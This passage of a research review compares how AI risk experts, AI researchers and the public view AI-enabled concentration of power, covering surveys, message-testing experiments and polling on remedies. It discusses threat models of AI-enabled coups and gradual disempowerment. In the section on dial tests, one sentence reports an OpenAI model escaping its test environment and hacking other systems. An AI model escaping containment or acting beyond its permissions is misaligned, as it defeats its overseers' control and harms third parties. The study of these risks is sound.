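Repeating the questions should remove disagreements caused only by misread definitions, and anonymity makes it harder for well-known members to sway the rest. Members could also move their ratings further from the group's. One saw that the others had rated vulnerability to overreliance on AI as low, decided they were underplaying it, and raised several ratings.

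The panel considered the 24 risks in the MIT catalogue, but each member rated severity only for the risks they knew about. Eighty of the 272 members said they had expertise in power centralization. For each risk they rated, members divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur by autumn 2030, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). If pₖ is the probability a member gives to level k, the expected severity is p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅.

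Power centralization averaged 3.47, about halfway between "substantial" and "severe". It ranked fourth, 0.02 points behind three risks tied for first: dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks. False information was fifth, at 3.44.

Power centralization and false information had similar averages, but the panel gave power centralization an 18 per cent chance of catastrophic harm if companies and governments carried on as they were, compared with 12.8 per cent for false information. The 95 per cent interval for power centralization runs from 12.1 to 24.8 per cent, so its place among the top five is uncertain on this measure too. In a second scenario, where companies and governments took practical and cost-effective steps against AI risks, its chance of catastrophe fell to 11 per cent, but it was still one of only five risks out of 24 above 10 per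 cent. A panel member explained that the organisations developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, which makes the process hard to reverse "through technical interventions alone".

Saeri and colleagues also asked panel members which three of the 24 risks concerned them most, regardless of their expertise. Power centralization came second, at 23.5 per cent, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 per cent. That is nearly twice the 12.5 per cent each risk would have received if members had spread their choices evenly. The published percentages fit a total of 213 respondents, which would put power centralization only seven people behind first place and three ahead of third.

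The panel was probably more worried than AI experts in general, because almost all its members worked on AI risk and some had put themselves forward. The severity ratings may be even higher because people who choose to study a risk tend to think it serious. The top-three question avoids this second bias, since members could choose risks outside their own field.

### What the panel meant by power centralization

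The 18 per cent is not the panel's estimate of the chance of a dictatorship. The catalogue's entry combines concentrated power with an unfair distribution of benefits, so members could rate it highly for either reason. The severity scale also covered ten kinds of harm. For democracy, "severe" included an authoritarian takeover and "catastrophic" included "authoritarian lock-in", but financial losses of more than $100 billion could also make a risk catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that members may have pictured different harms, and add that lock-in may be closer in gravity to 100 million deaths than to the 1 million that their scale puts at the same level.

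In the published comments, one member expected the largest AI firms to use their hold on computing power and distribution to drive out start-ups, and counted the resulting losses to investors and creditors as "severe" harm. Another noted that ten companies, most of them now AI companies, make up 38 per cent of the S&P 500 share index. A third thought AI firms might put their surplus wealth into land and mines, which ordinary people would experience as a cost-of-living crisis. A fourth worried that poorer countries would fall behind.

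These comments resemble what members of the public say about rich owners and a rigged economy, but give more detail about markets. One member went further and imagined the three largest AI companies selling their data to a government that uses it for surveillance. The companies and the government act together, as in some coup scenarios, but nobody seizes office. In that member's second example, people hand so many decisions to two companies' tools that the owners gain influence over everyone.

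None of the comments published under power centralization describes a coup, though the researchers printed only a selection, so other members may have described one. In their own discussion, the researchers raise the idea that rulers could stop needing people, citing the argument about gradual disempowerment. A high expert rating for power centralization is therefore only partial evidence that experts share the fear Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe.

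The panel also rated how vulnerable different groups are to each risk, and agreed that AI users are extremely vulnerable to power centralization. The study defined agreement as at least 90 per cent of ratings falling within one point of the middle rating. AI users themselves rarely raise this risk.

### What AI researchers say without a list

People who build and study AI rarely raise this risk either. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 people around the world who had written AI papers, run from 20 June to 22 July 2024. One open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers into about 50 categories, assigning up to three to each answer.

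Power concentration came up in 3.9 per cent of the answers (about 145), close to the shares for alignment and control (4.0 per cent) and existential risk (3.4 per cent). Malicious use was the most common topic, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

O'Donovan and colleagues illustrate power concentration with a few corporations' hold on computing power, data, labour and software. Some researchers with similar worries may have been counted under inequality (3.8 per cent), the profit motive (3.2 per cent) or technology companies (2.1 per cent). Power concentration and these three categories would together cover only 13 per cent, even if no answer counted in more than one. One per cent mentioned disempowerment, the category closest to the argument of Kulveit and colleagues.

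The 3.9 and 23.5 per cent do not show that risk specialists are six times as worried as other AI researchers, because the specialists chose three risks from a list, whereas the researchers had to name a single worry unaided. The researchers also answered more than a year earlier, before the publication of *AI-Enabled Coups* and the paper on gradual disempowerment.

But when asked directly in the same survey, most researchers agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. Like the public, they readily agreed with a statement about company power but seldom raised the subject themselves. This counts against the idea that ordinary people leave it out only because they know too little about AI, since the researchers know the industry well and most of them still named something else as their greatest worry.

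The survey is an imperfect guide to the whole field. Only 7.6 per cent of the people invited started it, and about 5 per cent completed it. Of the respondents, 77 per cent worked in universities or research organisations, where resentment of industry's influence is probably more common.

O'Donovan and colleagues also compared the researchers with members of the British public, who had answered some of the same questions for the Office for National Statistics in 2023. When choosing harms from a list, both groups put disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime in the top three. They differed much more on benefits, with 36 per cent of the public thinking that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with less than 1 per cent of the researchers.

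### The same people before and after a prompt

An American study shows how the same participants responded to open and prompted questions. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of 330 US residents with those of 100 people whom *Time* magazine had named in 2023 as the most influential in AI. The residents were an opt-in sample that matched the population on age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning. The influential people's views came from their interviews with the magazine. Because this group included artists, officials and executives, the researchers call its members "influencers" rather than experts.

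The residents first wrote their fears in their own words. Loss of jobs came up 144 times, irresponsible use of AI 66 times, misinformation 55 times and AI becoming uncontrollable 49 times. None of the 12 themes was about power in the hands of a few. The researchers reported only themes that at least ten people raised, so as many as nine people, or just under 3 per cent, could have mentioned it without it appearing in the results. The researchers may also have counted other mentions under irresponsible use, which included exploitation by corporations and governments.

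The residents then looked through a gallery of the influencers and had to read the hopes and fears of at least five. They then voted on ten random pairs from a set of 40 statements based on the influencers' views. For each pair, they had to imagine looking back from ten years in the future and choose which aim they wished "we" had spent money on. "Prevent centralizing power from AI in few hands" finished ninth of the 40 statements, and fifth of the 20 that expressed fears. Avoiding AI that operates without human oversight was third, and preventing AI from destroying humanity was sixth.

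This fear was therefore among people's higher priorities once they saw it written down, even though it had not emerged as a separate theme. Their votes may also reflect what they had just read, since some of the influencers had raised the same fear. The ninth-place ranking is also imprecise. With 330 people voting on ten pairs each, a statement could appear about 165 times on average (330 × 10 × 2/40). The margin of error on its share of votes would be nearly 8 percentage points, enough to change the order of neighbouring statements.

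Some other rankings fit less well with a fear of losing democratic control. "Promote inclusive and democratic AI development" ranked 33rd, and avoiding AI-driven competition between democratic and authoritarian countries ranked 39th. People may dislike a few holding power without wanting to spend money on giving more people a say. Or they may have taken "inclusive" to mean diversity.

Moreira and colleagues report that the influencers whose views were closest to the public's shared this concern about centralised power. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because the researchers measured closeness by how highly the public had ranked the statements that each group of influencers made. The public ranked the statement of this concern highly, so any influencer who raised it automatically seemed closer to the public.

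### Distrust of companies in both groups

American experts and the public agree most clearly about the conduct of AI companies. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* compares surveys of the two groups from the summer and autumn of 2024. But the groups differed widely in their concern about the growing use of AI, with 51 per cent of the public more concerned than excited, compared with 15 per cent of the experts. They also differed widely on jobs, with 56 per cent of the public highly worried that AI would eliminate jobs, compared with 25 per cent of the experts.

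Pew does not compare how much the two groups worry about control by a few people. Its closest questions are about confidence in companies and the government, and on these the groups differ much less than on the worries it does compare. Fifty-nine per cent of the public and 55 per cent of the experts had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Sixty-two per cent of the public and 53 per cent of the experts had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

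Experts' confidence in the companies also varied by employer. Sixty per cent of those at universities lacked confidence, almost the same share as in the public, compared with 39 per cent of those at private companies. As with the Reuters/Ipsos question about preventing harm, though, people who doubt that companies will act responsibly may be more worried about carelessness than about a wish to rule.

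| Study | Who answered | When | Nearest item to concentration of power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 AI risk specialists | September–November 2025 | Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | 23.5% put it in their top three of 24 |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 AI researchers | June–July 2024 | Power concentration, in their own words | 3.9% of answers |
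| Moreira and colleagues | 330 US residents | Published April 2025 | Preventing centralised power | No theme in open answers; 9th of 40 in votes |
| Pew Research Center | US adults and AI experts | Summer and autumn 2024 | Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | Public 59%, experts 55% |

All of these answers predate the AI news of 2026, so comparing them with public polls from that year would mix up differences between experts and the public with changes over time.

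### The case that they share one concern

Public answers mostly describe companies and wealth as they are today, whereas work on coups and gradual disempowerment describes a future in which rulers no longer need other people. One can see these as the same concern at two stages, because the first situation could lead to the second. A company that grows rich from AI can buy more computing power and build better AI. It can also lobby officials and become a supplier that the government cannot do without. Some of the Delphi panel gave similar reasons for thinking the risk persistent, including feedback between commercial and political power.

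People can share the experts' concern about concentrated power without foreseeing where it might lead. If one landlord bought every house in a village, his tenants might complain only about the rent. But they would probably also object if he started choosing the mayor, because in both cases nobody could refuse him. Likewise, people who tell interviewers that they have no say over AI are complaining about power in nearly the sense that experts use the word, the ability to get one's way despite resistance. Experts also describe how AI could give a few people that power, and a much worse outcome.

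The prompted results give this view some support. Participants in the Clearer Thinking study ranked concentration of power fifth of 16 concerns after reading a definition about control over society, and Moreira's participants ranked preventing it ninth of 40 aims. People who cared only about prices or privacy would have had less reason to respond this way. Supporters of different parties also differ little on whether AI companies want more power but widely on inequality, which suggests that the worry is about more than money.

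### The case that they only share a name

The opposite view is that what would satisfy one group might not satisfy the other. Suppose a country taxed its AI companies heavily, shared the proceeds among its citizens and protected their personal data. This would address many of the complaints that people make in polls and interviews. Yet a government funded by those taxes, with AI as its soldiers and officials, would no longer need its citizens, which is the situation that Kulveit and colleagues fear. In another country, with fairly equal incomes and no large technology companies, a head of state could use AI bought from abroad to seize power. Each danger can therefore occur without the other, which makes it harder to treat one as simply an early form of the other.

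Members of the public interviewed about AI tend to assume that companies will always need customers and that voters can replace a government that lets them down. Experts on AI-enabled coups worry about what happens when such assumptions fail. This is why the two groups can disagree about remedies such as government ownership of AI.

The public's distrust may also have little to do with AI. Americans feared corrupt officials more than anything else long before most had used a chatbot, and many already had reasons to resent technology companies. People with a long-standing distrust can still be right about a new danger. But if that distrust explains most of the answers, the poll figures might be much the same in a world where AI could never replace a soldier.

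The first case is more convincing about what people object to, and the second about what they expect to happen. Experts and the public both dislike the idea of a few people ruling everyone else, but we can learn little from this agreement because hardly anyone would say they wanted that. The disagreement is over whether AI could free rulers from needing other people. Members of the public rarely predict that it could, and neither do the Delphi panel members in their published comments on power centralization. On this evidence, the divide is between a fairly small group of writers who make this prediction and almost everyone else, including many AI experts.

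### Questions that could tell them apart

A pollster could ask about a seizure of government directly: "How likely is it that, within 20 years, a small group will use AI to take over this country's government and keep power against most people's wishes?" None of the questions described above does this. The Delphi severity scale mentions an authoritarian takeover, but only as one of many examples of harm. Someone could share the public's usual concern that technology companies have too much power but not the experts' prediction, because they think such a takeover is almost impossible. The pollster could also split respondents randomly into three groups and name a different culprit to each, such as a company's owners, the head of government or the generals. The answers would show whether people fear a takeover in general or only one by those they already distrust.

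People who worry about one AI risk tend to worry about them all, so a pollster who found a correlation between worry about company power and worry about a takeover would still have to control for general worry about AI. If x and y are the two concerns and z is a measure of general worry, the remaining correlation is (r_xy − r_xz r_yz)/√((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

The pollster needs a good measure of general worry. Suppose 16 concerns all correlate at 0.48, the average in the Clearer Thinking study, purely because of general worry. If she controls for only one other concern, such as plagiarism, concerns about company power and a takeover still correlate at 0.32 and seem specially connected. If she controls for the average of the other 14, the correlation drops to about 0.06. Only a correlation well above 0.06 would then suggest that people see the two as parts of the same danger.

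Another question, followed by "why?", could test whether people share the prediction: "If AI did most of the work in this country, including policing and soldiering, would it be easier or harder for ordinary people to make the government listen?" Someone who answered "harder, because the government wouldn't need us" would be making the experts' argument without using their terms. Someone who expected no change because people could still vote would not share the prediction, even if they strongly distrusted technology companies. The question would be just as useful in surveys of experts, since many who rate power centralization as severe may be thinking mainly of markets.

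## Experiments on whether wording changes the fear

Even a well-designed poll question only records what people think when asked. To find out whether a warning would change their minds, researchers randomly assign people to read different texts and then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups roughly alike beforehand, even in traits nobody measured, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the texts caused the difference.

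A change of opinion is hard to interpret without a comparison group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience before and after a Harvard book talk. People whose answers changed may have found the arguments convincing, or may have wanted to be polite to the speaker. In the pilot study described in *Effective AI Outreach*, 79 per cent of participants said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks after about three minutes with educational material. They judged the change themselves, and could probably guess which answer the researcher hoped for.

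### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics of extinction warnings say the warnings draw attention away from harms AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation, and that this suits the technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about attention. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 1,500 participants in the United Kingdom and 9,300 in the United States. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

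One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about present harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the style would be the same across groups. Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely each outcome is, and how large its impact would be.

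| Rating | Effect of the extinction headlines in an earlier experiment | Effect in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | −0.42, borderline after correction | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |

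The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should fall. In the second experiment, their perceived impact fell by 0.42. But Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and after they corrected for the chance that some would look true by luck, the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The drop did not recur in the third experiment. The P value in that experiment (0.45) implies a margin of error of about 0.29, so the true effect could lie between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4. A large distraction effect is therefore unlikely, though a small one is still possible.

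*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an online response to the study, cites it as evidence that one worry about AI seldom displaces another. That agrees with the surveys in which people who worried about one AI risk tended to worry about the rest. But participants could raise one rating without lowering another, whereas newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

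None of the 19 outcomes listed in the article concerns the power of companies or governments. The nearest are support for AI governance and the "perceived power of AI", which is about the technology, not its owners. The study therefore did not test the second half of the critics' complaint. The extinction headlines could have made readers more afraid of a rogue machine and less suspicious of the company that built it, and the ratings would not have shown it.

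### Whether warnings of extinction move people to act

Campaigners care less about ratings than about whether people sign petitions or call politicians. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have failed to prompt such action, and that campaigners should start with harms close to home, especially to jobs and children. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI and whose survey supplies much of their evidence. They take the danger of extinction seriously, and think public pressure over everyday harms could produce rules that also reduce that danger.

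Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons for the failure. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unreal. They also engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. All three reasons come from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI.

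Their own evidence includes an October 2025 test of 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. Fifteen times, each participant saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. In its simplest form, a message's score in such a test is (b − w)/s, where b and w are how often people picked it as best and worst, and s is how often it appeared. Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. No theme was about concentrated power. The closest was inequality. People were more likely to pick its messages as least persuasive, although they did better among those aged 25 to 34.

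A low score in this test doesn't show that a message has no effect, because one message in every set of four must come last, even if all four would move people a great deal. Participants also only judged which messages would make them likely to act, and people can greatly overestimate how likely they are to act. In a European and American experiment on AI and jobs, about 43 per cent of participants said they would sign a petition, but about 3 per cent did.

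Each theme also had only three messages, so a single one could shift its average. One sentence, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health, while the other two messages averaged about zero. A badly written sentence about extinction could have lowered the average for existential risk in the same way. The success of the jobs theme also calls for some caution, because people in the focus groups cared deeply about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain and rarely saw a reason for political action.

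A British trial using a different method supports the finding about extinction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder, describes a preregistered, randomised study of 3,467 adults that Social Change Lab ran in March 2026. The study measured how willing people were to act after reading about a harm. On the resulting index, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. The post gives no score for concentrated power. Social Change Lab also works on climate and animal rights movements, and its donors include the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, according to its funding request, *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*.

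Extinction came last in both countries, so its low ranking is less likely to be a fluke of wording. The order of the other harms seems less settled. Jobs came first in the American test, which had no environmental theme, but fell well behind the environment in Britain. Neither result shows why extinction does badly. The two accounts also disagree about trends in public concern. Trippenbach and colleagues say that concern about loss of control has held steady at around 60 per cent, but according to the post, which cites Seismic's survey, it fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years.

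People may have dismissed extinction because nothing had yet happened to make it believable. If so, events can change their minds, and Trippenbach and colleagues go too far in suggesting that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. In these tests, people turn a dial to show their reaction as they listen. The July 2026 script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The August script described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face. Engagious reports that participants, most of whom had not heard of the incident, no longer saw the future dangers as implausible.

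This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, because Engagious does not describe assigning people to the scripts at random and it changed other parts of the script between rounds. Trippenbach and colleagues could also cite the result, since they too recommend vivid, real examples. But they recommend them to steer campaigners away from talking about catastrophe, whereas in these groups a real example made catastrophe easier to believe.

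Extinction warnings can also work on politicians, a small but important audience. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that about three advisers at ControlAI, a campaign group, persuaded 125 politicians from several British parties to sign a statement recognising the risk of extinction. They did this in sixteen months, without a mass movement behind them. However, the analysis recommends giving the group more money, and the extinction warning may not be the only reason the politicians signed, because the statement also invoked national security.

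### Messages that mention a powerful few

The warnings compared in these tests are mostly about what AI does to people. Researchers have seldom tested a warning about who would control it, and none of the tests here measures the effect of such a warning on its own.

Engagious's wording comes closest to the experts' definition of concentration of power, and nearly matches it. Its script lists "humans using AI to gain control over others" among future problems, between people causing catastrophic harm with AI and AI threatening humans by itself. But participants heard this as part of one long story that began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, and Engagious doesn't report a separate result for it. Engagious also doesn't name a sponsor.

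The Institute for Family Studies, which has warned against stopping states from regulating AI, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026). Respondents saw five quotations in random order, without the speakers' names. Forty-four per cent of voters agreed with the Republican senator Josh Hawley's statement that AI "is operating to install a rich and powerful elite". Sixty per cent agreed with Pope Leo XIV's statement that AI's builders must cultivate moral discernment, and 32 per cent with the investor Marc Andreessen's that developing AI is a moral obligation.

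Hawley's quotation also says that AI is against the working man and undermines America, so people could agree with it because of jobs or patriotism. Randomizing the order of the quotations keeps position from favoring any one of them, but it does not show whether reading Hawley's changed anyone's view. The institute did run an experiment in the same survey, randomly varying a candidate's party and AI policy. The policies were liability for harm to children, limits on state regulation and faster permits for power plants, so the experiment did not test the fear of an elite.

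Some poll questions tie company power so closely to job loss that the answers can't show which one concerns voters. The Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) asked voters to choose between helping workers, even if this limited technology companies' profits, and helping the companies, even if they profited "while eliminating jobs". ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), a critique from a technology policy think tank, calls such choices false dichotomies. This is fair, because a voter may want both groups to prosper. Blue Rose could measure the effect of this wording by giving a random half of respondents a version without the clauses about profit.

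*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment in this group and the only one with a published result on company power. The academics, who had a grant from the Italian province of Bolzano, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. They randomly assigned each person to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician on AI and automation, or no statement. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers.

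It raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the share who mentioned job losses as a reason by 12.1 points. But it did not significantly change people's willingness to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements lowered that willingness by 3.0 and 3.5 points, respectively.

One outcome combined support for stronger regulation with support for breaking up large technology companies. All three statements raised this support slightly and by similar amounts, though the evidence was only borderline significant. If an optimistic statement about AI has the same effect as a pessimistic one, the content is unlikely to be the cause. Perhaps any statement about AI leads people to select more of the policies on a list. Battiston and colleagues also sorted people's reasons for or against intervention into eight categories, including "mistrust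 towards AI companies", but merged these into four for their main analysis. The original eight categories could show whether talk of job losses makes people more suspicious of the companies.

| Test | Participants | Who ran or funded it | Wording closest to concentrated power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | Seismic Foundation and partners | Inequality theme | Among the weaker themes; extinction weakest |
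| Social Change Lab's trial | 3,467 British adults | Social Change Lab, funded by donors | None among the published scores | Environment 100, jobs 58, extinction 14 |
| Engagious | Conservative and liberal focus groups | No sponsor named | "Humans using AI to gain control over others" | No separate result |
| Toscano and Stone | Almost 6,200 Americans | Institute for Family Studies | "A rich and powerful elite" | 44% of voters agree |
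| Battiston and colleagues | 11,418 people in three countries | Academics, with a provincial grant | Support for constraints on large technology companies | Slight rise after every statement |

A warning about a powerful few may prompt more action than one about extinction. In the British trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and it is easier to be angry with a billionaire than with a machine that does not exist yet. But the trial did not randomly assign participants to be made angry, so people who were already inclined to act may have been quicker to anger.

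### The experiment that would isolate the fear

A warning that AI will kill everyone and a warning that a few billionaires will use AI to rule differ in both the culprit and the outcome. If people responded more strongly to the second warning, researchers could not tell which difference was the reason. To find out, they would need to change only the culprit and keep the outcome the same.

Researchers could vary who takes over, as in a poll question about a takeover. One group would read about a company's owners, another about the head of government, and a third about an AI system that nobody can stop. In all three texts, ordinary people would permanently lose any say in how their country is run. A fourth group would read about job loss, a fifth about extinction, and a control group about something unrelated. The company version could borrow wording from *What concerns people about AI*, Clearer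 Thinking's list of worries, which describes making those who control the most advanced AIs "much more powerful than everyone else".

The texts would have to match in other respects. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, which reports a study of short stories about AI, stresses that researchers must keep length and tone constant. Researchers must also make clear what "AI" means. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) told participants that "AI system" meant the system's own behaviour, not the intentions of its developers or operators. Without such an instruction, some readers of the runaway-AI text would blame the company anyway, and the groups would differ less than intended.

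Right after reading, participants would rate their concern about each danger and get a chance to sign a real petition. An open-ended question a month or two later would show whether they still thought of the danger, and they might well not. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their participants again about two months later, the differences in policy preferences had disappeared, although an American election and the fall of the German government had happened in the meantime.

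Such an experiment would have to be large, because messages like these usually shift opinion by only a few points. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference d between two groups, each group needs about 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)²/d² people, where p is the share who give a certain answer. If p is near 50 per cent, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,570 people per group, or 9,400 across all six groups, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Detecting a 3-point difference takes about 26,000 people in total, half as many as YouGov interviewed for Anthropic.

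## What people want done, and how campaigns use the issue

Pollsters have asked Americans which remedies they would support, from published safety tests to the transfer of company shares. Most of the remedies are popular, but only some would spread control of AI more widely. Others would move control to the government or leave it where it is.

### Half of the companies' shares

The most radical of these proposals comes from Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont. In June 2026 he introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would transfer half the shares of the largest American AI companies to a public fund. Verasight (2026), a US survey firm, questioned 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June. Sixty-nine per cent supported requiring AI firms to transfer 50 per cent of their stock to a public fund, and 64 per cent did when the question tied the policy to Sanders. If Verasight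 gave each version to a random half of its sample, the five-point drop only just exceeds the margin of error on the difference, which is about 4.5 points.

Ben Leff, who runs Verasight, told CNBC that the public sees such funds as a way to distribute the industry's gains, according to Financial Express' *Tech layoffs are surging*. Sanders also presents the bill as a limit on power, objecting to AI's future being in the hands of "billionaires seeking to maximize their power and profit". Verasight's respondents could have said yes because they wanted a share of the money or because they wanted to curb the owners.

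Whether the fund would curb the owners depends on who votes with its shares. *Nazionalizzare metà delle big IA, due americani su tre sono d'accordo* (2026), an Italian news report, describes a seven-member board that the president would name and the Senate would confirm. The board could vote on company decisions that affect public welfare. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion. Without votes, the fund would spread the money but leave the present owners in charge, whereas voting power would give seven presidential appointees a say in every large American AI company at once. Verasight's release doesn't mention the board or its votes, so the 69 per cent is better evidence that people want to share the gains than that they want this board to share control.

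An expert worried about AI-enabled coups would probably look at the board first, because a president who wanted an AI system to prioritise his orders might have allies on it. Under the bill, though, the Senate could reject his nominees, whereas the public has no such say over the companies' founders and chief executives today. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want critical government systems to have several independent suppliers, and suppliers with the same large shareholder would be less independent.

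Some people who want stricter regulation oppose the bill for a related reason. According to Realtid's *Amerikaner stöttar förslag om att tvinga till sig AI-aktier*, a Swedish report, they worry that a government with a stake in the companies would have a financial reason to favour them rather than regulate them. Windfall Trust, a research firm quoted by Financial Express, points to another conflict. A fund that seeks the best return for citizens may want to buy shares in a foreign AI company, while one that seeks influence over the most advanced systems may need to invest at home. Other critics call the bill a forced transfer of private property that would drive investment and AI development abroad.

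### Rules, liability, data centres and a pause

Less drastic remedies get even more support. In the Verasight survey, 89 per cent wanted AI companies to publish their safety test results, and 81 per cent wanted the federal government to have authority to block the release of risky AI systems.

In a September 2025 survey, Gallup found that 97 per cent of Americans thought AI safety and security should be subject to rules. They disagreed about who should write the rules. Fifty-four per cent said the US government should, 53 per cent said companies should work together on shared rules, and some chose both. Only 16 per cent thought each company should be allowed to make its own. Seventy-two per cent wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety.

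Americans also want to be able to hold AI companies responsible after AI causes harm. Tokenfeed's *Americans trust AI companies less than almost anything else*, a short article on Anthropic's Public Record survey, reports that legal liability for harm was the top answer, at 47 per cent, when people were asked what would do most to ensure that AI benefits humanity. Putting safety before growth came second, at 44 per cent.

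Many people would go as far as pausing AI development. In an October 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, 64 per cent of adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers could prove it safe, and 5 per cent wanted development to go as fast as possible. *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a memo from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, cites the survey.

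Data centres are the one part of the AI industry that people can often vote on directly. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers in The Conversation, reports their August 2026 poll of 1,000 American adults. Sixty-five per cent opposed building data centres in their own communities, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 52 per cent of Republicans.

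| Remedy | Support | Effect on who controls AI |
|---|---|---|
| Move half of AI companies' shares to a public fund | 69%, Verasight | Spreads the gains; gives votes to presidential appointees |
| Let the federal government block risky systems | 81%, Verasight | Moves some power to the state |
| Make companies publish safety tests | 89%, Verasight | Leaves control with the companies but informs outsiders |
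| Have independent experts test AI systems | 72%, Gallup | Gives outside experts some influence |
| Let companies agree on shared rules | 53%, Gallup | Leaves control with the companies |
| Hold companies liable for harm | 47% chose it as a top answer, Tokenfeed | Gives courts and injured people some power; ownership stays the same |
| Pause advanced AI | 64%, cited by Public Citizen | Leaves the current leaders in place; the state has to enforce it |
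| Keep data centres out of one's own area | 65%, The Conversation | Gives local voters a veto; companies keep the centres they have |

Unlike these remedies, antitrust action could break up a company, and about two-thirds of Americans supported it in the Little Tech survey. Liability and published tests address carelessness more than deliberate efforts to gain power.

A pause is harder to classify. It would preserve the leading company's position, but Davidson and his colleagues expect a modest lead to grow very large once AI does AI research better than people do. A pause that began before that point and applied to everyone would keep the gap from widening. But if the government exempted its own military projects, the pause could leave the state with the only AI still improving.

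The power to block the release of a dangerous system could also concentrate control, because a government might keep using a system it had withheld from the public. The government would then have the kind of exclusive access that coup plotters could exploit. Voters who support the veto presumably expect that nobody would use a blocked system.

### Why people who fear companies turn to the government

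People who fear the AI companies can reasonably ask the government to restrain or even own those companies. They can vote against a president, and a court can overrule him, but they have never had a vote on who runs OpenAI. They are also comparing the government with the companies as they are now, so a public fund only has to seem better to them than control by a few billionaires.

Experts see a greater danger in public ownership of AI because a president who had replaced soldiers and officials with AI would no longer need the people who might refuse to help him ignore an election result. Public ownership could then remove the check that made it seem safer than private ownership.

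Many Americans who want government to restrain AI companies don't seem to trust it much. When Verasight asked people whom they would trust more, if they had to pick, to determine whether an AI model is safe, 30 per cent chose the US government over leading developers such as Anthropic. But 81 per cent wanted the government to be able to block a release, so at least 51 per cent wanted it to have this power without trusting its judgement more than the companies'. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) notes that Anthropic and the government were in a dispute over the safety of a new model at the time, so some respondents may have been taking sides in it.

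Other polls also found limited trust in the state. Forty-nine per cent of Verasight's respondents wanted the government to have the final say on safety standards, far fewer than wanted it to be able to block risky systems. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, only one in ten voters thought the president should regulate AI, according to Public Citizen, yet the president would name the board of Sanders' fund. Anthropic's Public Record survey found that trust in the federal government to decide how AI develops was only slightly higher than trust in AI companies. People may want the government to be able to stop AI companies, which requires less trust in it than wanting it to run them.

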